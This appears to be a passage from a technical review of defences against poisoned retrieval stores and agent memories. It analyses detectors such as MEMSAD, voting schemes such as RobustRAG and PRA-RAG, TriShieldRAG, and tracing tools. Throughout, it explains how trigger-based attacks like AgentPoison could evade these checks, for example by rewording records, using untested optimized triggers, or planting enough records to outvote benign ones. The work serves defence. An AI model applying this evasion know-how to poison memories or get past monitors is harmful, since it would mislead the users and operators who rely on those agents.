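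The detector flags any document that scores above the 95th percentile of the clean set. It caught more than 98 percent of planted documents with MedCPT and with SPECTER, a retriever for scientific papers. Checking vector length alone caught fewer than half. With Contriever, the length check caught over 95 percent, probably because this encoder gives longer texts longer vectors. The Mahalanobis detector also caught more than 95 percent of PoisonedRAG's texts.

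The detector needs a set of clean documents associated with the questions the operator wants to protect. Its threshold is set to flag 5 percent of that clean set. If the rest of a two-million-document collection resembled the clean set, the detector would wrongly flag about 100,000 documents. It could flag clean documents on other subjects at a higher rate, because they also lie far from the clean set.

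Xian and colleagues did not test optimized triggers. When Gowda applied the Mahalanobis distance to agent memories, it flagged all the poisoned records but also 96.4 percent of the benign ones. In random pairs, AgentPoison's record scored as more suspicious than the benign one only 42 percent of the time. This is worse than chance, although in theory the method seems suited to detecting AgentPoison, whose uniqueness loss pushes records away from benign ones.

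Gowda attributes the false alarms to the variety of entries in an agent's memory, but the small calibration sample could also be a cause. The paper's main detector uses 50 benign records for calibration, and each embedding has 384 numbers. Fifty embeddings can vary around their mean in at most 49 independent directions. If the Mahalanobis test used the same 50 records with little shrinkage, almost any new record would look extreme.

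The test also says little about remote records, because Gowda's version of AgentPoison's records was fairly close to the target queries.

### MEMSAD: similarity to past queries

Gowda's own detector, MEMSAD, flags records that are unusually close to what users ask. It keeps a rolling history H of recent queries and scores each candidate record c before the agent stores it:

s(c) = the highest value of cos(E(c), E(q)) over all q in H

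The operator scores a set of benign records in the same way and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. MEMSAD rejects a candidate if

s(c) > μ + κσ

The main tests use κ = 2 and a combined score, which averages a record's highest similarity to any query in H with its mean similarity to all of them, so that the detector also catches records that are moderately close to many queries. Scoring takes about a millisecond per record.

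*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns that a classifier based only on embeddings can confuse poisoned documents with relevant clean ones, because both are close to queries. MEMSAD therefore works only if poisoned records are even closer to queries than useful ones.

Gowda reports no false positives in 20 trials with 1,000 benign records each. Another table in the paper, with the same κ and memory size, gives false-positive rates of 9.0 and 13.8 percent for two of the attacks, even when the calibration queries matched the users' subjects. The rate was 37 percent when half the queries matched and over 95 percent when the queries were random. The paper doesn't explain why the trials had no false positives when the table shows rates of 9.0 and 13.8 percent, so an operator shouldn't rely on the zero.

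Lowering κ to 1 makes the threshold stricter, but it also caused MEMSAD to reject 10 percent of benign records in a memory of 200 records. In a simulation of 20 agents with a shared memory, however, only the stricter setting stopped the poison from spreading. With κ = 2, the poison reached 90 percent of agents after 14 steps, the same as with no defence.

### The gradient coupling theorem

Gowda's main theoretical argument is that an attacker can't make a record look less suspicious to MEMSAD without also making it harder to retrieve. Let e be the record's embedding, q\* the past query closest to it, and R(e) = cos(e, E(q\*)) its similarity to that query. If the detector's score D is an increasing function g of R, then

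∇D = g′(R) ∇R

The two gradients point the same way, so any small change δ that lowers the detection score (δ · ∇D < 0) also lowers the similarity that retrieval uses (δ · ∇R < 0).

Gowda acknowledges that this direction of the theorem follows immediately from the chain rule. In the other direction, for any detector whose score does not rise with R, there is a continuous path to an embedding that ranks higher but looks less suspicious.

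The theorem is correct for the highest-similarity score but doesn't extend to the combined score that the tests used. Gowda claims that any small change that lowers the combined score also lowers R, as long as the gradient of the mean similarity doesn't point too strongly against the gradient of the highest similarity. The proof shows only that the gradients of the combined score and R have a positive dot product, which doesn't prove this claim.

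For example, suppose the gradient of the highest similarity is (1, 0) and the gradient of the mean similarity is (0, 1). The combined gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and the proof's condition holds. A change of (0.1, −0.3) lowers the combined score by 0.1 but raises the highest similarity by 0.1. The record ranks higher, yet the detector is less likely to flag it, so the claimed guarantee fails.

### Was the trigger in the query history?

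The theorem concerns similarity to a query in the history, but the attack depends on similarity to a future query that contains the trigger. These are the same only if the history already includes that query or a very similar one.

On the circle used earlier, suppose past queries are at 10 and 30 degrees, and the benign records are at 0 and 40. Each benign record scores cos 10° = 0.98. A poisoned record at 120 degrees scores cos 90° = 0, so MEMSAD rates it the least suspicious of the three. If the history also contains a triggered query at 115 degrees, the poisoned record's score rises above 0.99.

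Gowda's results show the same reversal. MEMSAD detected none of AgentPoison's records at any threshold tested when the history contained only ordinary queries, but it detected all of them at κ = 2, with all six encoders tested, when the history contained triggered queries. The thresholds roughly explain the difference, since a poisoned record's cosine similarity with ordinary queries was about 0.45, below the threshold of 0.48, while its similarity with triggered queries was about 0.78, far above the threshold of 0.43.

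The perfect result therefore assumes that someone has already used the trigger. An optimized string is unlikely to have been used when the attacker first plants the record, and the operator can't add it to the history without knowing it. MEMSAD also checks records only before storage, so a triggered query that arrives later doesn't expose a record already in memory. An operator could rescore the whole store after each new query, but by then the agent might already have acted on the poisoned record.

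MEMSAD might do better against natural triggers such as those in Phantom and BadRAG, because real queries about a brand or politician would already be in the history. Gowda did not test those attacks. The detector would also have to tell a poisoned passage about a popular subject from the benign passages that users want.

### What the certificate requires

Gowda also gives a condition under which detection is supposed to be certain. Let a be the poisoned record's similarity to the victim's query, b the highest similarity of any benign reference record to that query, and η the possible error in the calibrated threshold. The claim is that MEMSAD always detects the record if

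a − b > κσ + η

The certificate covers a poisoned record only if the record beats the best benign one by a wide enough margin. A poisoned record that ranks first by a smaller margin would still be retrieved.

The proof explicitly assumes that the victim's query is in the history. For AgentPoison, this again means that the history must contain the trigger. The proof also assumes that at least one benign record is fairly similar to the victim's query, which may not be true.

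Suppose the average benign score is 0.40, κσ is 0.08 and η is 0.02, so the threshold is 0.48 and the required margin is 0.10. An unusual query might have a similarity of only 0.25 with the best benign record and 0.40 with the poisoned one. The margin is 0.15, so the condition holds. But if no other past query is closer to the poisoned record, it scores 0.40, which is below the threshold, and MEMSAD accepts it.

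An optimized trigger makes this case more likely because it moves the query away from benign records. The condition would also need to require that b be close to or above the average benign score.

### The perfect score for combined defences

Gowda reports that a composite of several defences caught every poisoned record and rejected no benign ones. One component is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the operator puts into the wording of legitimate records so that the system can reject any record without it. Another compares each candidate record with 16 fixed probe queries. The table shows detection rates in percent when MEMSAD's history contains only ordinary queries.

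| Defence | AgentPoison | Dong and colleagues' attack | InjecMEM | Benign records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Rules that look for suspicious text | 60 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Probe queries | 100 | 7 | 60 | 1 |
| MEMSAD | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Composite | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The watermark achieves the composite's perfect score by itself, so the result is no evidence that embeddings helped.

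The paper also defines the composite in two incompatible ways. In the main text, it is a weighted vote in which the watermark needs support from the text rules or the probe queries. For the attack by Dong and colleagues, the rules and queries together caught at most 47 percent of the records, so this vote couldn't have caught 100 percent. The appendix describes a composite that rejects a record if any of the watermark, MEMSAD or the probe queries flags it. That composite could catch 100 percent, but it would also reject the 1 percent of benign records that the probe queries reject.

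The watermark works only if the operator controls what enters the store. The paper acknowledges that the watermark can fail when an agent automatically saves conversations. According to the appendix, MEMSAD catches the attack by Dong and colleagues in that case, but the table shows that MEMSAD and the probe queries together could catch at most 47 percent of that attack's records and 80 percent of InjecMEM's.

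The samples were also small. The AgentPoison result used five planted records, and detecting all five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48 percent, even if the records were independent. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini also identified every poisoned record just by reading the text, which Gowda attributes to the records' openly command-like language. Better-disguised records might be harder for the text-based defences to catch.

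### Continuous changes and changes of wording

The coupling theorem covers continuous changes to an embedding. Gowda proves that its guarantee doesn't extend to an attacker's word substitutions, which move the embedding in jumps.

The practical effect of this is less clear. In one test, reworded records evaded MEMSAD 80 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the attack, and were retrieved as often as before. But in another table, MEMSAD still caught all of AgentPoison's reworded records and 80 percent of those from Dong and colleagues' attack.

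The query history may explain the AgentPoison discrepancy. Rewording changed the record's similarity by only about 0.01, far too little to bring a score of 0.78 below a threshold of 0.43. The first test may therefore have used ordinary queries, since MEMSAD doesn't catch AgentPoison's records with those queries even in their original wording. The other discrepancy remains unexplained.

An extended version, MEMSAD+, also compares each record's letter patterns with those in benign records. It raised detection of InjecMEM's original records from 20 to 60 percent and of its reworded records from 0 to 40 percent. Gowda calls this only a partial solution.

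### Spectral methods and trigger inversion

Researchers developed several other detectors for backdoors in trained models. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a set of embeddings varies most and flags the embeddings that lie far along it. Activation clustering groups a model's internal representations and checks for a suspicious group. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that produces the backdoor's behaviour, in order to recover an unknown trigger.

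*Backdoor in the Loop* tests these methods on retrievers with backdoors in their weights. The detectors try to distinguish triggered queries from clean ones and don't inspect stored records. The paper measures their performance by AUROC, the chance that a random triggered query gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 50 percent. The table shows the average distance from 50, in percentage points, on held-out questions. PICCOLO and Neural Cleanse are trigger-inversion methods.

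| Method | Backdoor that returns irrelevant passages | Backdoor that returns one chosen document |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| Activation clustering | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| PICCOLO | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 38.2 | 25.0 |

The measure behind these seemingly strong results ignores the direction of the difference. An AUROC of 3.5 percent counts the same as one of 96.5 percent, even though at 3.5 percent the detector almost always scores the clean query as more suspicious. An operator would need to know in advance whether higher or lower scores indicate an attack.

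These figures are also not false-positive rates. As a rough guide, suppose the AUROC is 96.5 percent and both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. A detector that caught 90 percent of triggered queries would then also flag about 10 percent of clean ones. If 80 of 10,000 queries (0.8 percent) contained the trigger, the detector would catch 72 of them and raise about 990 false alarms. An attacker who prepares the retriever to evade detection can also weaken most of these signals.

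*DisarmRAG* instead looks for tampering in the retriever's weights. Its attack edits a retriever to affect only a few queries, which the researchers argue makes trigger inversion nearly impossible. They compared how the weight matrices' energy was distributed across their main components and found no difference between the edited retriever and two benign ones.

This test is weak evidence that the edit is undetectable. The two benign retrievers were the original Contriever and apparently its further-trained version, and their figures also matched to two decimal places. A measure that can't detect ordinary further training is unlikely to detect a small edit.

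Trigger inversion faces another problem when the attacker poisons the store instead of the model. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) searches for a visual trigger that makes the embeddings of different images highly similar. AgentPoison uses its compactness loss to optimize a text trigger for much the same effect, and Chen and colleagues found suitable strings for encoders without backdoors. Finding such a string therefore wouldn't prove that an encoder had a backdoor or reveal which string an attacker had planted in the store.

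## Limiting the harm of a poisoned record once retrieved

Text filters and embedding detectors miss some poisoned records, and models differ widely in whether they refuse to store them. Other defences are therefore designed for cases where poisoned records reach the language model. They aim to stop those records from controlling the result or to limit who they can affect.

### Answering from each record separately

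Ordinary RAG puts all k records into one prompt, so a single poisoned record can change how the model treats the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024; not the Xiang who led *BadChain*) proposed a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question k times, reading one record each time, so a poisoned record can corrupt only its own answer. The system then combines the answers.

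With multiple-choice questions, the system can simply take a vote. Suppose p of the k records are poisoned, and the benign records give v₁ votes to the leading answer and v₂ to the runner-up. The attacker can add at most p votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

v₁ − v₂ > p

The table works this out for k = 5 and lists the votes for the correct answer first. In the last two columns, one benign record is irrelevant and the model replies "I don't know".

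| Poisoned records | Votes if all benign records help | Result | Votes if one benign record is irrelevant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–1 | Correct | 3–1 | Correct |
| 2 | 3–2 | Correct | 2–2 | Tie |
| 3 | 2–3 | False | 1–3 | False |

Free-text answers are harder to count because differently worded answers, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest", can mean the same thing. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then answers the question using only those keywords. Another version adds up the model's next-token probabilities across the records, so each record can change a token's total by at most 1.

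The keyword threshold matters a great deal when k is small. For short answers, the default is 0.2 times the number of answers, capped at 3. With ten answers the threshold is 2, which removes a false keyword that only one poisoned record supports. With five answers it is 1, which removes no keywords. An operator who retrieves five records would have to raise the threshold to 3 to get the protection shown in the first half of the table.

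Xiang and colleagues tested the defence with ten records, one of them poisoned, on 100 questions from each question set. On RealtimeQA, which asks about recent news, Mistral with the defence answered 71 percent of questions correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69 percent for ordinary RAG. The defence cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on the same set from 80 to 15 percent. For 38 percent of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the poisoned record contained. With five of the ten records poisoned, they could prove this for none of the questions.

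The attacks in these tests were PoisonedRAG and prompt injection, neither of which uses a trigger. The guarantee should still cover trigger attacks, because it depends only on how many retrieved records are poisoned, not on why the retriever returned them.

### How many records AgentPoison needs

Chen and colleagues argue that AgentPoison can "easily bypass" RobustRAG because it causes every retrieved record to be poisoned, but they don't test this. Their reasoning is sound, and the attacker doesn't even need to poison every retrieved record. A majority is enough to win the vote, so at k = 5 the attacker needs only three.

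But the argument depends on k, which the operator controls. The table applies the vote count to the numbers of records Chen and colleagues planted, assuming every benign record helps.

| Agent | Planted records | Largest k they can fill | Smallest k at which benign records form a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 20 | 41 |
| Question answering | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Health records | 2 | 2 | 5 |

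In nearly every test of the healthcare attack, retrieval returned only poisoned records, but at k = 5 the attack could supply at most two of the five votes. The version of AgentPoison with a single planted record could supply only one.

Planting more records takes this kind of attacker little effort, however, because the same records work for every triggered query. If an operator raises k from 5 to 10, the attacker needs six records instead of three to win the vote, which is a small obstacle for someone who can already write to the store.

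The trigger also moves the query away from the benign records, so any that the retriever still returns may have little to do with the question. If four benign records produce "I don't know" and one poisoned record produces the attacker's answer, the attacker's answer wins by one vote to zero. None of these experiments measured how often this happens.

### Choosing a typical group of records: PRA-RAG

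RobustRAG needs a separate answer for each record. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, instead combine the records before the model answers:

1. The system retrieves K records and forms every possible group of n.
2. It joins the embeddings of the records in each group into one long vector.
3. It finds the group whose vector is the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of all the group vectors.
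4. It averages the embeddings in that group, giving more weight to records closer to the query, and passes the result to the language model.

If most groups contain no poison, the selected group should be a typical benign one. The condition for this majority is

C(K − p, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where p is the number of poisoned records and C counts the possible groups. The default settings are K = 8 and n = 3, which give 56 groups. With one poisoned record, 35 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, so the condition fails. Simple voting among eight useful records could tolerate three poisoned ones, so grouping makes the guarantee considerably weaker.

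The guarantee limits the angle by which poisoning can move the selected group's embedding, which is less useful than guaranteeing a correct answer. For Mistral under PoisonedRAG's attack on Natural Questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, and an embedding that moves that far could easily lead to a different answer. According to the main text, the method doesn't need clean and poisoned records to be clearly separated, but the appendix assumes they are in order to show that the selected group is clean.

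The measured results are better than the theory. The table gives percentages for Mistral under PoisonedRAG's attack. Tan and colleagues describe 20 percent of the retrieved records as poisoned, but they round the number down, so one of the eight records was poisoned.

| Defence | Natural Questions: accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | False target answers | HotpotQA: accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | False target answers |
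|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 26 | 46 | 55 | 17 | 48 |
| RobustRAG | 67 | 66 | 9 | 57 | 56 | 24 |
| PRA-RAG | 60 | 62 | 1 | 49 | 37 | 3 |

PRA-RAG was better than RobustRAG at preventing the attacker's answer, but on HotpotQA it gave far fewer correct answers, which the attack success rate alone doesn't show.

In another test, four of 20 records were poisoned. Of the 1,140 possible groups of three, 560 were clean, just under half, so the guarantee didn't apply. The attack still succeeded at most 2 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues list BadRAG among the attacks the defence is meant to address, but none of the four kinds of poisoning they tested used a trigger. Several AgentPoison records with the same trigger would probably lie close together, and enough of these records could make a poisoned group look typical.

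### Layers with a shared blind spot: TriShieldRAG

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, combined three checks in the hope that each would catch what the others missed. The first scores individual documents for repetitive wording and suspicious patterns, such as a copy of the target question. The second ranks the retrieved documents by a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

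Consistency measures how much of a document's wording also appears in the other retrieved documents. The third check sends the same question to Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2. If no two answers match, the system drops the least trusted documents and tries once more.

Against the original PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions, the defence cut attack success from 79 to 1 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the check for a copied question. Every poisoned document scored exactly 0.5, the lowest score the system blocks.

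Mohanty and colleagues then replaced the copied question in each document with an ordinary title, and all 500 documents passed the first check. The change made the attack less effective against an undefended system, where it succeeded 56 percent of the time, but it succeeded 62 percent of the time against a system with all three checks. On HotpotQA, the rates were 86 percent without the defence and 85 percent with it.

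The blind spot is that the second and third checks both depend on the same set of retrieved documents. Poisoned documents that repeat one claim look consistent with each other, and three models that read the same poisoned context tend to make the same mistake. Mohanty and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents among the five retrieved:

| Poisoned documents | Attacker's answer, % | Average agreement between models |
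|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99 | 0.96 |

The models agreed with each other most in the cases where they were almost always wrong. If each record were used to produce a separate answer and the answers were put to a vote, three useful benign records would outvote two poisoned ones, but this system gave the attacker's answer 42 percent of the time with two poisoned documents. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that separating the evidence, as RobustRAG does, matters more than using models from different companies.

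They didn't test AgentPoison. Its poisoned records contain a different task plus the trigger, so they wouldn't set off the check for a copied question. If these records filled the context, the models would probably all give the attacker's answer too.

### Checking how an agent uses its memories

The simplest check is to have a second model read the retrieved memories and remove any that look dangerous. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses this method as a baseline, with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as auditors. An auditor could flag a stored command to delete patient data, but it would have more difficulty detecting AgentPoison's driving records, where every solution is correct and only the repeated trigger is odd.

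*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives a line of reasoning from each related memory, measures how far each departs from the consensus, and filters out the outliers. It also saves a "lesson" about each detected failure to guide later decisions. The abstract argues that a harmful record can look innocent in isolation because it does harm only in a particular context, which describes trigger attacks well.

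*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95 percent of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15 percent. This is weak evidence about triggers because the survey doesn't break the results down by attack. Its description of A-MemGuard also differs from other accounts, naming a different lead author and placing the check before storage instead of after retrieval.

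*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports that A-MemGuard's consensus check works against attacks that plant few records but fails when consistent forged entries become the majority. The check also needs more than one retrieved memory to compare. *MemForm* (2026), which tested an adapted version, had to skip the comparison when only one was retrieved. A-MemGuard may therefore suit an attack like MemPoison, which plants one record, provided the agent retrieves several relevant memories. It seems poorly suited to AgentPoison when there are enough poisoned records to fill the context.

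RevPRAG looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. It can work even when the poisoned text looks normal, but it needs access to the model's internals, which closed commercial models don't provide. Mohanty and colleagues point out that its evaluation didn't include attackers who adapt to the patterns it looks for. It is also uncertain whether a pattern learned from false facts would reveal a misleading example in an agent's memory.

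Another approach is to ignore the memories and check whether the planned action fits the user's request. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) recommends such checks because poisoned memory can divert an agent even if it contains nothing openly harmful. If a doctor asks for a test result and the agent plans to delete the patient's record, the mismatch is obvious. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes PerMIT, which requires confirmation of the exact value an agent passes to a particular tool.

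An action check would probably work well against AgentPoison's healthcare attack but poorly against its driving attack. A sudden stop is sometimes the right response to a passenger's request for a safe journey, so the check would need to account for the traffic as well as the request. It would also do little about false answers, because giving one involves no unusual action. Chen and colleagues didn't test such a check.

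### Origins, permissions and separate stores

An operator can also record where each memory came from and restrict what untrusted memories may influence. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches a cryptographic signature and a trust label to each entry. When the agent derives a new memory from existing entries, it also links the new memory to those entries.

These links matter most in a selective memory. If an agent summarizes a poisoned web page, the summary is the agent's own work, and its text may look benign. A record of its origin still shows that the summary came from an untrusted page.

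TriShieldRAG provides some evidence that origin labels aren't enough when they are only part of a score. Mohanty and colleagues labelled the injected documents as poisoned in their tests, which they admit is an unrealistic advantage. Even so, when four of the five documents were poisoned, a poisoned one ranked as most trusted for 32 percent of Natural Questions queries. A firm rule, such as never letting an untrusted memory authorize a deletion, might work better, but these tests didn't include one.

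In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for signs of coordination in the metadata of retrieved records, reasoning that an attacker who controls several accounts or feeds leaves traces there. An attacker who plants a single record in one conversation would leave much less evidence of this kind.

Restricting who can write to the store blocks AgentPoison's original route, which requires adding records directly. It doesn't help if the store copies material from a source that anyone can edit, and it doesn't stop MemPoison's attacker, who only talks to the agent. Giving each user a separate store keeps that attacker from reaching other people through conversation, but the attacker could still reach them through documents their agents read.

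Separate stores also prevent users from benefiting from each other's experience, so some systems allow limited sharing. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes MAPLE-Guard, which checks a private memory again when the agent moves it into shared memory. The main reason to use permissions and separation is what they make impossible, since the trigger experiments didn't compare stores with and without them.

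### Tracing and deleting a poisoned record

If a user reports a harmful action, the operator can use a log of retrieved records to identify the few that may have caused it. After a trigger attack, the operator also now has a query that contains the trigger, and can search the whole store with it to find other records it retrieves. The same query would also give Gowda's detector the triggered example it needs in its history.

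RAGForensics is a tracing system that retrieves candidate texts in rounds and has a language model judge which ones caused a false answer. In Tan and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 46 to 7 percent with Mistral and from 45 to 3 percent with Vicuna. With no attack, Mistral's accuracy fell from 61 to 41 percent, which suggests that the system also removed useful texts. This loss of accuracy is serious if the system runs on every query, but more acceptable if an investigator uses it after an incident and reviews each deletion.

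Deleting the original record may not be enough. The *A-MemGuard* abstract warns that an agent can store the result of a corrupted action as a precedent, which then encourages the same mistake. Mohanty and colleagues note that a cached answer can also outlast the document that caused it. The operator therefore has to find everything the agent derived from the poisoned record. Zep Agent Skills, another system in the long-term memory survey, links each learned skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system withdraws the skill from search until it is repaired.

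### Costs and fitness for agents

The table uses published measurements to compare the drawbacks of the defences. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, relative to the same system without the defence and with no attack.

| Defence | Cost in time | Change in benign accuracy | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | 1.16 to 3.65 times ordinary RAG | At most 7 points lower on short answers | PoisonedRAG, prompt injection |
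| PRA-RAG | About 6 seconds per query with Mistral | 1 to 14 points lower with Mistral and Vicuna | PoisonedRAG and three others without triggers |
| TriShieldRAG | Three to six model calls instead of one | Not reported | PoisonedRAG, original and adapted |

Tan and colleagues measured about 26 seconds per query for RobustRAG, more than four times PRA-RAG's time. But RobustRAG took less than two seconds in Xiang and colleagues' short-answer tests, so the ranking may depend heavily on hardware and on whether the separate answers run in parallel. PRA-RAG also slows quickly as K grows. With Mistral, it took 65 to 72 seconds at K = 16 when it compared all groups. Sampling 200 groups instead reduced this to about 12 seconds.

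All three defences in the table were built for questions with factual answers, but agents use past tasks as examples for planning. Passages that answer the same factual question should agree, whereas different past tasks can properly lead to different plans. If the agent follows each example separately, disagreement may just mean that the examples suit different situations. Extracting keywords from the plans would lose the order of the steps, and averaging the embeddings of several programs might not produce a usable example. RobustRAG also leaves to future work questions that require combining several records, which agents do routinely.

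Voting is more plausible when the agent chooses from a few actions, such as stopping or continuing to drive. Even then, the safe action would win only if the agent retrieved enough relevant benign memories to outnumber the poisoned ones an attacker can plant. For an agent that can delete data or send messages, checking the final action avoids the need for a benign majority, because the check can reject an unrequested deletion even if every retrieved memory supports it.
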